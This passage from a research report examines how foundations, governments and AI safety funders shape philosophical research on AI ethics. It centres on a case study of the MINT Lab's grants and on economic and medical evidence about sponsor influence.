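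Evidence could answer those questions, so the grant isn't in the last column. But the project's eventual aim is "virtue-aligned AI", and someone will have to decide which parts of human moral reasoning a machine should copy. If most participants would lie to protect a friend, the researchers could describe that tendency precisely without knowing whether a chatbot should share it. Including the grant would double the number of philosophical projects on Templeton's list but add only 7 per cent to the money.

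Schmidt Sciences is paying a team led by Abigail Firey at the University of Kentucky to build a chatbot for exploring views of morality and justice in papal writings from the fourth and fifth centuries. The project involves AI and ethics, but its ethical questions are about what popes thought, so it doesn't count as normative or philosophical AI research. It would count if the team also studied whether it is ethical for a chatbot to speak on behalf of a dead pope.

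The third case is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $166,000 for Rethink Priorities' worldview team. The grant isn't among the 13 because AI is only one of the causes the team compares, but the results might affect AI research more than most of those 13 grants. For example, if donors decided that future people count for much less than people alive now, some might move their money from AI safety to malaria. The fund's $60,000 for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which is for work on big questions about humanity's future, is hard to classify for the same reason. Including both would bring the fund's total to 15 entries and $2.8 million.

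### What the counts can miss

Leshinskaya's grant shows that a title can reveal little about the work it funds. The count excludes another grant on the same Templeton list, $259,500 for "Character Matters: Values and Resilience in the Digital Age", because its title doesn't mention AI, but the project may well involve AI. John Templeton Foundation's *Announcing $8M in New Projects to Cultivate Character in the Digital Age* describes a group of grants on technology and young people, four of which focus on AI. The ten life-sciences grants left out of the count could also include work that compares animal and machine intelligence.

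These gaps matter most for Templeton, since two more AI grants would double its figure. Misclassifying one organisation would barely change the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total, but the fund gives general support, so there is no way to know how much of an organisation's money goes to philosophy. Forethought, for example, could spend its $103,000 on a moral philosopher or on an economist.

The lists also cover different things. Templeton's includes physics and religion, Schmidt's comes from a single humanities programme, and CIFAR's was for AI safety from the start. Differences between their percentages therefore partly reflect what each list covers. The individual grants are a better guide to which questions each kind of funder will support.

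### Who pays for which question

A single round is a small sample, so the next table adds grants from other years and programmes. Several are new here:

- Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence* records $233,680 for Seth Lazar to study whether people who let machines make moral decisions lose the ability to make them well.
- Templeton World Charity Foundation's *What do theories of consciousness predict about consciousness in animals* records $200,000 for Claudia Passos Ferreira at New York University, whose project also covers infants and machines.
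- Open Philanthropy recommended $210,552 for research at the Université de Montréal on AI consciousness and on whether AI systems could matter morally.
- Templeton Religion Trust features work by Caroline Tee at Glasgow on contrasting views of existential risk, though the title doesn't mention AI.

The table uses the average award for CIFAR's projects. A dash means no clear example turned up, though the funder might still accept one.

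| Question | Templeton foundations | Schmidt Sciences | Governments and universities | Safety funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue and moral skill | Tay, Purdue ($3,591,675); Lazar, ANU ($233,680) | – | – | – |
| Legitimacy and power | – | Landemore, Yale (AI2050) | Indigenous governance of AI, CIFAR (about $125,000) | AI & Democracy Foundation ($195,000) |
| Fairness | – | – | Gaps in maternity care, UT Austin (up to $50,000) | Wang, Cornell ($170,000) |
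| Agents' duties to users | Tarassenko, Oxford ($236,995) | McIlraith, Toronto (AI2050) | Inzlicht, CIFAR (about $125,000) | Center for Humane Technology ($468,000) |
| Moral status | Passos Ferreira, New York University ($200,000) | – | – | Université de Montréal ($210,552) |
| Catastrophic risk | Tee, Glasgow | AI safety research ($10 million) | Alignment Project, UK (£27 million for 60 projects) | Machine Intelligence Research Institute ($1,607,000) |
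| Value specification | Leshinskaya, UC Irvine ($257,797) | Danks, Virginia ($1 million) | Possnig, CIFAR (about $125,000) | Meaning Alignment Institute ($149,000) |

Priorities overlap most on moral status, where two funders with very different purposes paid nearly the same amount for related research. Templeton World Charity Foundation classified its grant under "Big Questions", while Open Philanthropy classified its grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

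Interest in the subject has grown since those grants. Freitas-Groff noted in 2025 that the model card for Claude 4, Anthropic's published description of the system, devoted 22 of its 123 pages to whether the system might matter morally. Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* observes that some users already treat AI models with deliberate kindness. Public funders don't seem to support work on moral status on the same scale.

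All four kinds of funder support work on which values to give AI, but that work takes different approaches. Leshinskaya measures how people reason, Danks studies how AI changes what they value, Possnig's team tries out voting methods, and the Meaning Alignment Institute asks people which values are wiser. Another John Templeton Foundation project will bring computer scientists together with philosophers, social scientists and theologians. Its abstract begins with the physicist Donald MacKay, who turned down an invitation to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI research began. MacKay thought intelligence needed meaning, will and moral awareness as well as computation. The project's organisers believe AI developers still treat values too simply, as little more than patterns in behaviour.

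The results of these projects could conflict. Suppose 70 per cent of a town wants its library's chatbot to recommend only books suitable for children. A vote might lead to the rule being adopted. A study of moral reasoning might find that many supporters hadn't thought about adult readers, and Danks might find that those supporters had stopped expecting libraries to stock difficult books. Even if all three projects were funded, someone would still have to decide whether the majority should get its way.

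### Questions with one payer, or hardly any

Virtue is the only row with a single kind of funder. It includes Tay's and Lazar's projects. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Understanding Whether, When, and How Artificial Intelligence Can Strengthen Human Virtues* describes another, a $233,999 project by a psychologist, a developer of responsive AI agents and a doctoral student in philosophy. Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences' *JTF awards CTNS three-year project on Virtue and AI* announces a $445,000 grant starting in 2022. That project also covers whether an AI system could itself be virtuous, according to John Templeton Foundation's *Virtuous AI*. Including the grant for Tarassenko's study of children, the five grants total about $4.7 million.

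Safety funders also have a reason to care about Lazar's question about moral skill. Many plans for controlling powerful AI depend on people noticing when a system recommends something wrong. If people get worse at moral judgment because machines do it for them, they will also get worse at supervising the machines. However, none of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entries is obviously for research on this question.

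Fairness research appears to receive little funding, with only one lab at Cornell and a small seed grant in Texas, partly because the table leaves out many funders. Researchers produced much of the large literature on biased algorithms without needing grants from any funder in the table's four columns, so a young researcher in the field could reasonably work without applying to them.

Legitimacy is worse funded. Three of its four cells have a grant, but the two with known amounts come to about $320,000, less than a tenth of what Tay received. The empty Templeton cell is surprising, because the John Templeton Foundation cares about free societies and has paid for related research. According to the foundation, one of its projects will run randomised trials of AI agents that take part in online discussions, to see whether they make people more open-minded. Duke University and the American government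 are also contributing. The project's abstract describes a free society largely in terms of its citizens' character. But open-minded citizens could still have no say in how a company runs the platform where they talk.

The row on agents' duties is full, but nobody in it directly funds work on whether an airline may block a customer's AI agent. Tarassenko studies what AI does to children's habits, Inzlicht studies patients who trust chatbots too much, and McIlraith wants systems to consider people's welfare. The Center for Humane Technology campaigns against products that exploit their users. All of this work concerns how a system should treat its user. Pattison and colleagues' question also involves a third party, the airline, which has its own rights and computers.

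### Present harms and future catastrophes

People often divide AI funders into those who worry about present harms, such as biased software, and those who worry about a future catastrophe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants roughly fit this division. Its clearest grants for work on present harms went to Wang's lab and the Center for Humane Technology, which together got $638,000, or about 2 per cent of the round.

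The division explains less well who chose what. The Fairness recommenders directed the most money, $318,000, to GovAI, which is better known for research on governing very powerful AI. That was nearly twice what they directed to Wang's lab. They directed nothing to the Center for Humane Technology, whose money came from the Main and Freedom tracks and the simulated average. The $3.6 million for applications aimed only at fairness is also a poor guide, because applicants picked that label themselves, and someone who fears a catastrophe can also believe that it would hurt the powerless most.

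The John Templeton Foundation doesn't fit neatly either. Its call for research on intelligence mentions the fear that superintelligence will lead to human extinction. The foundation invites applicants whether they want to speed AI up or slow it down, and asks them "whose hand should be on the wheel?" A safety funder could have written these parts of the call, but probably wouldn't have included its mention of bees. So far this is mostly a promise, since no title on the early 2025 list refers to a catastrophe.

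The bigger problem is that much of the research concerns neither present harms nor catastrophes. Whether a machine can be conscious is one example. Another is a slow loss of moral skill, which might take thirty years and kill nobody but could still be among the worst things AI does. The John Templeton Foundation also describes a project on how AI is changing the way people interpret texts, remember and mourn. If a widow talks every evening to a chatbot that imitates her husband, a philosopher might want to study her case precisely because it isn't clear that anyone has harmed her.

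These funders differ in what they hope to change. The Templeton foundations mostly want to improve the people who use AI, while safety funders want to change AI systems and the rules their makers must follow. Schmidt Sciences pays largely for better tools, and CIFAR's projects are mostly about what people believe and whom they trust. There are exceptions, including Tay, who will redesign chatbots to improve their users.

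Suppose a chatbot persuades a retired man to sell his house and put the money into a bad investment. A Templeton grantee might study how the chatbot could have made him more prudent. A safety researcher might study whether the model was deceiving him, and a CIFAR team might study why he trusted it. A political philosopher might ask what gave the company the right to advise millions of people about their savings, and would probably have the most trouble of the four getting a grant.

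## A case study of the MINT Lab's grants

Seth Lazar launched the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at the Australian National University (ANU) in April 2022. Besides Lazar, the lab now lists three research fellows, a research engineer, five doctoral students and three research assistants. Together, Lazar and the lab have received money from nearly every kind of funder that supports normative AI research.

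The lab has since moved to the School of Government and Policy at Johns Hopkins University. Lazar most likely started there around the beginning of 2026, after winning all the grants below. Johns Hopkins doesn't publish a starting date, and the lab's timeline dates the move to January 2025, which is probably a year too early. According to Lazar's Johns Hopkins faculty page, which includes an item from February 2026, he was a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind before he joined the university. The lab dates that six-month visit from June 2025. His Carnegie Endowment biography lists the visit alongside his post at ANU, and the MINT Lab's older website still listed ANU as its home in late November 2025.

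### What the lab received

The table is based on MINT Lab's announcements. The exact Templeton figures come from the foundation's pages, including Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Language Model Agents and Society*. A dash means the lab's announcement gives no date.

| Payer | Amount | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $233,680 | July 2021 to June 2024 | Whether automating moral decisions weakens people's moral skill |
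| Australian Research Council (Future Fellowship) | About A$1 million | – | The political philosophy of AI |
| Australian Research Council (Linkage) | A$495,000 | – | Socially responsible insurance in the age of AI |
| Insurance Australia Group | A$350,000 | – | The same insurance project |
| ANU | A$100,000 | – | The same insurance project |
| Google | $10,000 | February 2023 | The social impact and nature of language models |
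| AI2050 | $50,000 | – | Workshops on the normative philosophy of computing |
| Not named | $50,000 | Nine or ten months from April 2024 | A "moral conscience" for AI agents |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $480,000 | 2024 | General support |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $999,986 | November 2024 to November 2027 | The social impact of language-model agents |

At 65 US cents to the Australian dollar, these awards total about $3.1 million. Templeton supplied about 40 per cent, the Australian Research Council 31 per cent, the Survival and Flourishing Fund 16 per cent and the insurer 7 per cent. The lab lists the fellowship as "$1m", presumably in Australian dollars, since a Future Fellowship pays about that much over four years.

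The insurer contributed 71 per cent of what the council paid for the project. The insurer or another partner presumably covered the rest of the required match with staff time or other in-kind support. The Gradient Institute, the University of Sydney and ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence project also took part.

The AI2050 grant was for field-building. MINT Lab's *Schmidt Sciences AI 2050 Normative Philosophy of Computing Grant* cites a workshop at Kioloa, ANU's coastal campus, as an example.

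Lazar won the "moral conscience" grant with Aaron Snoswell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Daniel Kilov, but the lab didn't name the funder in its announcement. Johns Hopkins names OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, among Lazar's funders, but the lab lists no award from either. One of them may have funded the project, though this is a guess by elimination.

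### One grant in two vocabularies

Templeton World Charity Foundation describes the larger of its two grants as a study of whether AI agents can "scaffold and enhance, rather than supplant, human agency". The team will predict the agents' effects on society, work out norms for "virtuous" agents, and turn those norms into proposals for designers and regulators. Stone's announcement to the lab's readers, *MINT Secures ~USD1m Grant for Language Model Agents Research*, leaves out virtue and presents the same grant as support for a "safe, decentralised" economy of agents that could shift the balance of power online, a possibility the foundation doesn't mention.

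An agent that haggles with an airline for its user would fit both accounts. It would enhance the user's agency, as the foundation hopes, and take some power from the airline, as the lab hopes. Lazar's team probably supplied much of the foundation's text in its application, so the difference suggests that the lab chooses its words for its audience, but not that it planned different research for each one.

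The Survival and Flourishing Fund recorded its grant to the lab as general support, but Stone, in *MINT Lab Secures Grant for Sociotechnical AI Safety Research*, said it would pay for research on sociotechnical AI safety. The lab had already used that term for a workshop at Stanford in November 2023, so it does not seem to have borrowed the term from this safety funder.

The lab used the same phrase for a sponsor with quite different concerns, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. Lazar advised the institute in the 2024–25 academic year. According to MINT Lab's *Seth Lazar Joins Knight Institute as Senior AI Advisor*, his project there would advance sociotechnical AI safety. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Seth Lazar Joins Knight Institute as Senior AI Advisor* (2024) describes the subject as the risks that advanced AI poses to democracy.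 The lab seems to use the phrase as its own label for a broad range of work, whoever is paying.

### Stated questions and published papers

*Moral sensitivity*

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) is the paper most clearly linked to a grant. Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral question before anyone points it out. The paper's acknowledgements credit the Templeton grant on agents, whose description included a plan to develop ways to systematically evaluate the "ethical sensitivity" of language models. The paper appeared twenty months after the grant began.

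The paper also credits an Australian Research Council grant, number LP210200818. "LP" stands for Linkage Projects, and the only Linkage grant on the lab's list is the one on insurance. So the insurance project, which an insurer helped to fund, very probably also supported tests of moral sensitivity in language models.

An insurer could have a use for such tests. Suppose a woman reports a burst pipe to a claims chatbot and mentions that she has left home because she is afraid of her husband, who is on the same policy. A morally sensitive system wouldn't send him her new address. Still, none of the 30 titles on the lab's publication list mentions insurance. The closest is probably *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), in which Lazar and Stone ask where in a predictive system the demands of justice apply. Partners in Sydney may have written about insurance separately, but the insurer's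 money doesn't seem to have limited Lazar's group to studying insurance.

*From building a conscience to testing for one*

Three of the four people who won the conscience grant later wrote *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), which proposes judging models by the quality of their moral reasoning as well as their answers, so a model that reached the right verdict for a terrible reason would score badly. The same three and two colleagues wrote *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which criticises existing tests of moral competence and proposes one with several dimensions. Its acknowledgements list two research assistants and a colleague but no funder.

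Both papers are about measuring moral competence, whereas the grant was for developing a conscience. The researchers may have decided that they needed a way to recognise a conscience before they could claim to have built one. This shift looks more like a normal change in the course of research than obedience to a funder.

*Agents*

Lazar was writing about AI agents before the Templeton grant on them began in November 2024. His *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), published that spring, is subtitled "Anticipating and Evaluating the Societal Impacts of Language Model Agents". The foundation describes the first phase of the project as "anticipating and evaluating Generative Agents' societal impacts". Lazar may have been preparing his application when he wrote the essay, so the timing doesn't rule out some influence from the foundation. But the most natural explanation is that he was already interested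 in the topic and the foundation agreed to fund his work on it.

Several later papers from the lab address questions on the foundation's list, including how agents should interact with one another and whether they will strengthen or threaten democracy. Pattison, a doctoral student in the lab, and Boulos, a lab affiliate, wrote about whether an airline may block a customer's AI agent, which falls under the foundation's question of what agents should be permitted to do. Matching topics don't prove that the grant paid for the papers. But the grant shows that a Templeton foundation will support research on rules for companies and their products, and not only on the character of the people who use them.

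*Moral skill*

If a funder shaped any of the lab's topics, the most plausible candidate is human moral skill. The foundation's challenge on morality in the machine age was based on the same worry as Lazar's project, and he may have chosen the topic partly because he knew the foundation would like it.

The project led to at least one paper, Lazar and Schuster's *Attention, Moral Skill, and Algorithmic Recommendation* (2024), on how recommendation systems affect people's development and exercise of moral skill. This danger differs slightly from the one in the grant, because someone whose feed never shows her a neighbour in trouble may get less practice at noticing when people need help, even though she hasn't delegated any decision to a machine.

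*The lab's changing themes*

The lab's older website had four research themes, and each corresponds to a large grant:

- AI and power matches the Future Fellowship.
- Ethics for AI agents matches the larger Templeton grant.
- Moral skill matches the smaller one.
- Sociotechnical AI safety matches the award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The lab didn't drop moral skill as soon as the grant for it ended. The theme was still on the lab's website in November 2025, seventeen months later, which is some evidence that the funders didn't set the lab's agenda.

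The lab has since replaced all four with "normative competence", "governing agents" and "post-AGI political philosophy". Normative competence is the ability to recognise the reasons that apply to one's actions and to act on them. The lab now asks many of the same questions about machines that it once asked about people. It also says its purpose is to help design institutions that will preserve liberal democracy. This purpose suits its new host, a school of government in Washington, and the move may have influenced the description as much as any grant did.

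The Future Fellowship is the hardest to assess because almost everything the lab does could count as political philosophy of AI. It supported Lazar while he published several papers on legitimacy and authority and worked on a book, *The Algorithmic City*, which grew out of his 2023 Tanner Lecture at Stanford. Such a broad fellowship is useful to a philosopher, but it provides no evidence here because he could hardly have strayed from its topic.

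### Do the conclusions suit the funders?

Google gave Lazar $10,000, and DeepMind later hosted him for six months. In June 2025, the month that visit began, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar published *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They argue that if the dominant platforms control people's AI agents, the agents will deepen surveillance and make it harder for customers to leave. Google is one of those platforms, so the paper suggests that Lazar was not trying to please it.

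In another paper, Lazar and three colleagues make a moral case for letting language-model agents recommend things to people, on the grounds that they could serve users better than current algorithms do. That conclusion is good for Google's business of selling agents but bad for its business of selling advertising beside a feed, so it is hard to say whether it favours the company overall.

The moral-skill project raises a different concern. When Templeton World Charity Foundation described the grant, it said what Lazar's team would investigate and part of what the team would argue. The team would argue that AI would let people improve their moral skills in other areas, for example because some automation would free them for the morally demanding parts of their personal relationships. A manager who lets software assign the holiday shifts might have more time for an employee whose father has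 just died.

That may well be true, but the team committed itself to this view before doing the research. Philosophers often, and reasonably, know roughly what they will argue when they apply for a grant. But the foundation could see that it was paying for a hopeful answer. A proposal to argue that people would lose their moral skill and get nothing back might have been less likely to get funded.

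The central question of the larger Templeton grant also favours one answer, though less strongly. It is how AI agents can enhance human agency instead of supplanting it. A philosopher who thought most people would be better off letting software run much of their lives could take part, but she would be arguing against the project's premise. Lazar probably didn't find this constraining, since he had been writing about the power of algorithms over people for years.

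People connected with the lab don't all reach the same conclusions. Lazar has defended democratic duties of explanation, while Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* (2025) against the popular view that individuals have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. These positions are compatible, since a bank might owe the public an explanation of how it scores borrowers without owing each rejected borrower an explanation of her score. But if funders dictated the lab's message, it would probably be simpler.

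### The 2024 S-Process result

The lab's grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is its most informative about how grantees are chosen, because the fund published what each part of its panel recommended. The figures below come from the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| Source | Amount for the MINT Lab |
|---|---|
| Main Track (6 recommenders) | $4,000 |
| Freedom Track (3 recommenders) | $0 |
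| Fairness Track (3 recommenders) | $8,000 |
| Simulated average recommender | $20,000 |
| **Total recommended** | **$32,000** |
| Speculation Grant already awarded | $480,000 |

The panel's $32,000 was the sixth-smallest of the 80 recommendations on the list, while the lab's Speculation Grant was the second-largest. The fund counts a Speculation Grant towards whatever the panel recommends and then pays any difference. If *Y* is the Speculation Grant and *Z* is the recommendation, the extra payment is:

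max(0, *Z* − *Y*) = max(0, $32,000 − $480,000) = $0

The lab got nothing more, but it also had nothing to pay back. It kept $448,000 above what the panel recommended.

Seven recipients in the round had Speculation Grants larger than their recommendations, by a total of $0.85 million. The MINT Lab accounted for 53 per cent of this excess, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute for $207,000, and the other five together for $192,000.

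Individuals rather than the panel therefore selected the lab for nearly all of this money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), about 40 Speculators had a combined budget of roughly $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. A typical budget was $400,000, so either more than one Speculator supported the lab or its supporter had an unusually large budget. The programme's early grants included $20,000 for a cave exploration society, and the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warned that individuals had chosen these early grants "instead of a committee that reflects the values of the fund at large".

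The fund hasn't said who approved the MINT Lab's grant. Lazar was on its public list of Speculators by February 2025, but the list doesn't give his start date, and there is no sign that he had any part in the award to his lab.

The recommenders may have settled on $32,000 because they knew the lab already had $480,000, rather than because they thought its work was poor. Any recommendation below $480,000 would then have made no difference to the lab, so even someone who admired it might have preferred to concentrate on applicants who still needed money. The Fairness recommenders directed $326,000 to an AI governance lab at Brown University and $365,000 to Emma Pierson's work at Berkeley, and the fund lists no Speculation Grant for either.

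That explanation is probably incomplete, because the panel recommended a total of $1.62 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund even though it already had $1.12 million in Speculation Grants. The simulated average also gave the MINT Lab more than all twelve human recommenders did together. This fits a panel in which several people saw some value in the lab but hardly anyone ranked it near the top, and the S-Process gives little to applicants in that position.

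The Survival and Flourishing Fund's cumulative list on its website shows $480,000 for the lab in the 2024 round, among grants the fund says it recommended through the S-Process or a separate committee. A reader would naturally credit the panel with the full amount, which is fifteen times what it recommended. The award is good evidence that somebody with a safety funder's budget valued normative research, but weak evidence that safety funders in general do.

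The lab doesn't appear in the fund's 2025 list or its list for the 2026 Main Round, though it may not have applied. The 2026 round comes to $63.64 million, with Dustin Moskovitz contributing alongside Tallinn.

### Why one lab can't settle the matter

Lazar chose where to apply, and he presumably approached a Templeton foundation about moral skill and a research council about political philosophy because he expected each to like the idea. If so, his topics would match his funders' interests even if no funder had influenced what he studied.

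The technology was also changing. When the moral-skill project began in 2021, the obvious worry was software that made decisions for people. By early 2024, companies were building agents on language models, and Lazar was giving lectures on catastrophic AI risk at Purdue University and elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money arrived around the same time, but many philosophers who never had a grant from the fund turned to the same subjects. A study of one lab can't show how much of the shift was due to the money and how much to the changes in AI.

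It is also hard to say which grant paid for which idea. The moral-sensitivity paper credits two, and a researcher paid by one grant can have her best idea while working on another. Having several funders may have protected the lab. If Templeton had disliked a conclusion, Lazar could have relied for a while on the council or the safety fund, an option that a philosopher with only one funder would not have.

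The largest gap is the rejected applications, which the lab's published list of grants omits. If Lazar had also proposed a study in 2022 of what delivery companies owe the drivers their algorithms manage, and three funders had turned it down, he would have worked on something else and the list would be the same.

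## How funding changes which questions are studied

Suppose that most philosophers of AI used to write about who should have power over technology companies, and that most now write about whether chatbots make people kinder. Suppose also that a rich foundation cares a great deal about kindness. Its money could have contributed to the change by four routes:

- Switching: philosophers drop their old question and take up the one that pays.
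- Rewording: they keep studying power but describe their work as a study of kindness.
- Selection: the foundation finds philosophers who already cared about kindness and gives them time to write.
- Training: the philosophers it funds take on more students, who later have students of their own.

Asking grantees whether a funder pressured them can show, at most, whether they switched questions. Templeton's grantees may have felt no pressure even if selection and training changed their fields.

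### The price of a new topic

A philosopher has reason to switch when:

(interest in the new question + chance of a grant for it × value of that grant) − (the same sum for the old question) > cost of switching

Interest is how much she would value working on the question without a grant. The loss from switching includes months spent reading, a half-finished book, and her reputation among the people who referee her papers. The example below uses invented numbers, all in the same units.

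| | Old question: biased lending | New question: chatbots and kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 50 | 30 |
| Chance of a grant | 5% | 25% |
| Value of the grant | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 60 | 130 |

The new question is ahead by 70. A doctoral student who has written one chapter on lending, and who would lose 40 by switching, will switch even though she finds kindness duller. A professor with two books on lending might lose 150, so she stays with lending. To get the professor to switch, the foundation would have to raise the value of its grant from 400 to more than 720.

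Rewording an application is much easier than changing the research question. If a professor can present her work on lending as a study of kindness in banks, she keeps the question she prefers and only has to write a different application. Rewording should therefore be common wherever funders accept it, and the MINT Lab's two descriptions of one grant suggest that it happens.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated the cost of switching research topics for biomedical scientists. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which issues some calls for research on narrow topics, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Each of these calls set aside about $2 million to $3 million.

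In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers describes his study of scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning an NIH grant differed because of unrelated budget limits. This let him separate the effect of a grant from the winner's talent. He reports that winners published more than losers and that their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for, but that both effects faded after four to five years.

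He then looked at how much each call offered, how similar it was to each scientist's earlier work, and who applied. From these he estimated that a scientist would need an expected award of about $4 million to change her research by 30 per cent. The expected award is the chance of winning a grant multiplied by its value, as in the formula, so someone with a one in four chance would need a grant of about $16 million, far more than the NIH's common grants provide.

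Scientists responded much more to how closely a call matched their work than to the money it offered. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Directed calls mostly attract people who already work on similar topics, so Myers's results are evidence that selection matters as well as that switching is expensive.

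His dollar figures probably don't apply to philosophers, who don't have laboratories to refit or technicians to retrain. The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellows wrote about AI for $60,000 each, so it would very likely take well under $4 million to get a young philosopher to change topics. Philosophers also have less use for large grants than biologists do, so raising the amount may have little effect once it covers their salaries.

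Myers thinks the more productive scientists who apply for directed research may more than offset its extra cost. He also worries that the cost of switching topics keeps scientists working on "funding-friendly but socially inefficient ideas", and in 2019 he knew of no grant meant just to let a scientist change focus. The Center for AI Safety's fellowship came close to offering this to philosophers.

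### Longer and looser grants

A funder can also affect researchers' choices by giving them more freedom. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists who had NIH grants. HHMI tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its scientists experiment, while NIH grants come with short review cycles.

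The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995, tracking their work until 2006. They compared this group with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 who held a special NIH award for promising projects, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009). They counted papers among the most cited 5 per cent and 1 per cent in each field, and measured creativity partly by how often new keywords appeared in a scientist's work.

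The HHMI scientists did much better than the comparison groups. The blog Nintil replies that the effect is so large it may be too good to be true, and that HHMI chooses from a narrow elite. HHMI's selectors may have been good at spotting people who were about to do their best work, and the comparison can't fully rule this out. Azoulay himself says it isn't clear how well HHMI's funding model would scale.

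The keyword measure would need to be applied carefully in philosophy. A philosopher who replaces "autonomy" with "agency" in her abstracts may be studying a new question, or she may be describing the same work in terms that suit a new funder.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academics how hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms would affect their research. Longer grants made respondents more willing to take risks, but only if they were tenured professors. Both longer and larger grants made respondents less concerned with speed.

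These were answers to a survey, and people may behave differently with real money. But the difference makes sense, because someone with a permanent job can spend four years on an idea that fails without losing it, while a postdoctoral researcher needs results to show a hiring committee. A four-year grant to a philosophy lab might let the professor study whether an AI system could be a person, while her postdoctoral researchers still write low-risk papers about transparency.

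### How a field can tilt without anyone changing their mind

The numbers below come from an invented example in which two camps of philosophers start out the same size. One is interested in the character of people who use AI, and the other in the power of companies that make it. Funders prefer the first camp, which grows by half in each round of funding. For simplicity, the second camp stays the same size.

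| Round | Character camp | Power camp | Character camp's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| 3 | 135 | 40 | 77% |

After three rounds, the split between the camps is 77 per cent to 23 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind and nobody in the power camp has lost a job. If *r* is the favoured camp's advantage per round and *n* is the number of rounds, its share is *r*ⁿ ÷ (*r*ⁿ + 1).

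Selection and training can each contribute part of the advantage. Suppose six members of the character camp stay in the field for every five from the power camp, a selection advantage of 1.2, and the character camp trains five students for every four in the power camp, a training advantage of 1.25. The combined advantage is 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. After three rounds, the character camp would reach 63 per cent with the selection advantage alone and 66 per cent with the training advantage alone.

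The result also depends on whether the funders create new jobs. If universities had only 80 posts to fill throughout, the power camp would fall from 40 people to about 18. The model also assumes that students share their teachers' interests. Philosophy students often don't, and an ambitious one may build her reputation by attacking her supervisor's view, so the true effect could be much smaller.

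Holman and Bruner argue in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, using the history of medicine and a formal model, that industry can bias a scientific community without corrupting anybody. They assume that scientists use different methods and that the community rewards merit. For example, some researchers might test a heart drug by checking whether it steadies patients' heartbeats, while others check whether patients live longer. If the drug steadies heartbeats but doesn't extend lives, its maker has reason to fund the first group. With more money, that group publishes more and gets better jobs, and newcomers copy its successful methods.

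The effect of the company's money can spread without anyone being dishonest, because universities hire the people with the best records, as they should.

Philosophers disagree about methods at least as much as heart researchers do. Some start with people's intuitions about cases, some build mathematical models, and some interpret religious or literary texts. A funder can back one method without arguing against the others, as Templeton did with Notre Dame's love ethic. If a funder backs the wrong approach in medicine, someone can eventually expose the mistake by running a large trial and counting the deaths. Philosophers can find a bad argument in a popular theory, but they are unlikely to find anything so conclusive.

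### Lessons from drug trials

Medicine also offers good evidence on whether sponsors affect conclusions, since most trial reports list their funders. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, included 75 papers on trials of drugs and medical devices in its 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

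Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether a product worked. For example, if 60% of other studies found that a drug worked, about 76% of sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

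The usual flaws in method couldn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies were, if anything, better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the drug. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies.

A company can reply that it pays for large trials only when it has good reason to think a drug works, so it should expect more favorable results than other sponsors get. This may explain some of the difference in results, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between results and conclusions.

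*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that industry-funded animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, reported smaller benefits than independent studies but more often favoured the drug in their conclusions. Conclusions were favourable in 18 of 19 studies with industry money and 21 of 28 without it. The samples are small, and the difference in conclusions could conceivably be due to chance.

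Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) gives a Cochrane team's list of ways a sponsor can influence a study: the framing of the question, the design, conduct and analysis of the study, selective reporting, and "spin". Sponsors can influence the framing of questions in philosophy too. The same careful philosopher will write different papers in response to "How can AI agents enhance human agency?" and "Should people be allowed to live without AI agents?"

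Selective reporting and spin can also occur in philosophy. A philosopher might not publish her best objection, or she might show that a chatbot would have rights if it could suffer and then omit that condition from the abstract. Readers could check for spin by comparing the arguments in funded and unfunded papers with their abstracts, as the reviewers compared results with conclusions.

The figure of 1.27 doesn't apply to philosophical papers, because they have no measured outcome like a patient's blood pressure. If philosophers funded by AI safety funders conclude more often than others that AI is dangerous, the money may have biased them. They may also be right, and may have gone to those funders because they already believed it.

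### Companies and AI departments

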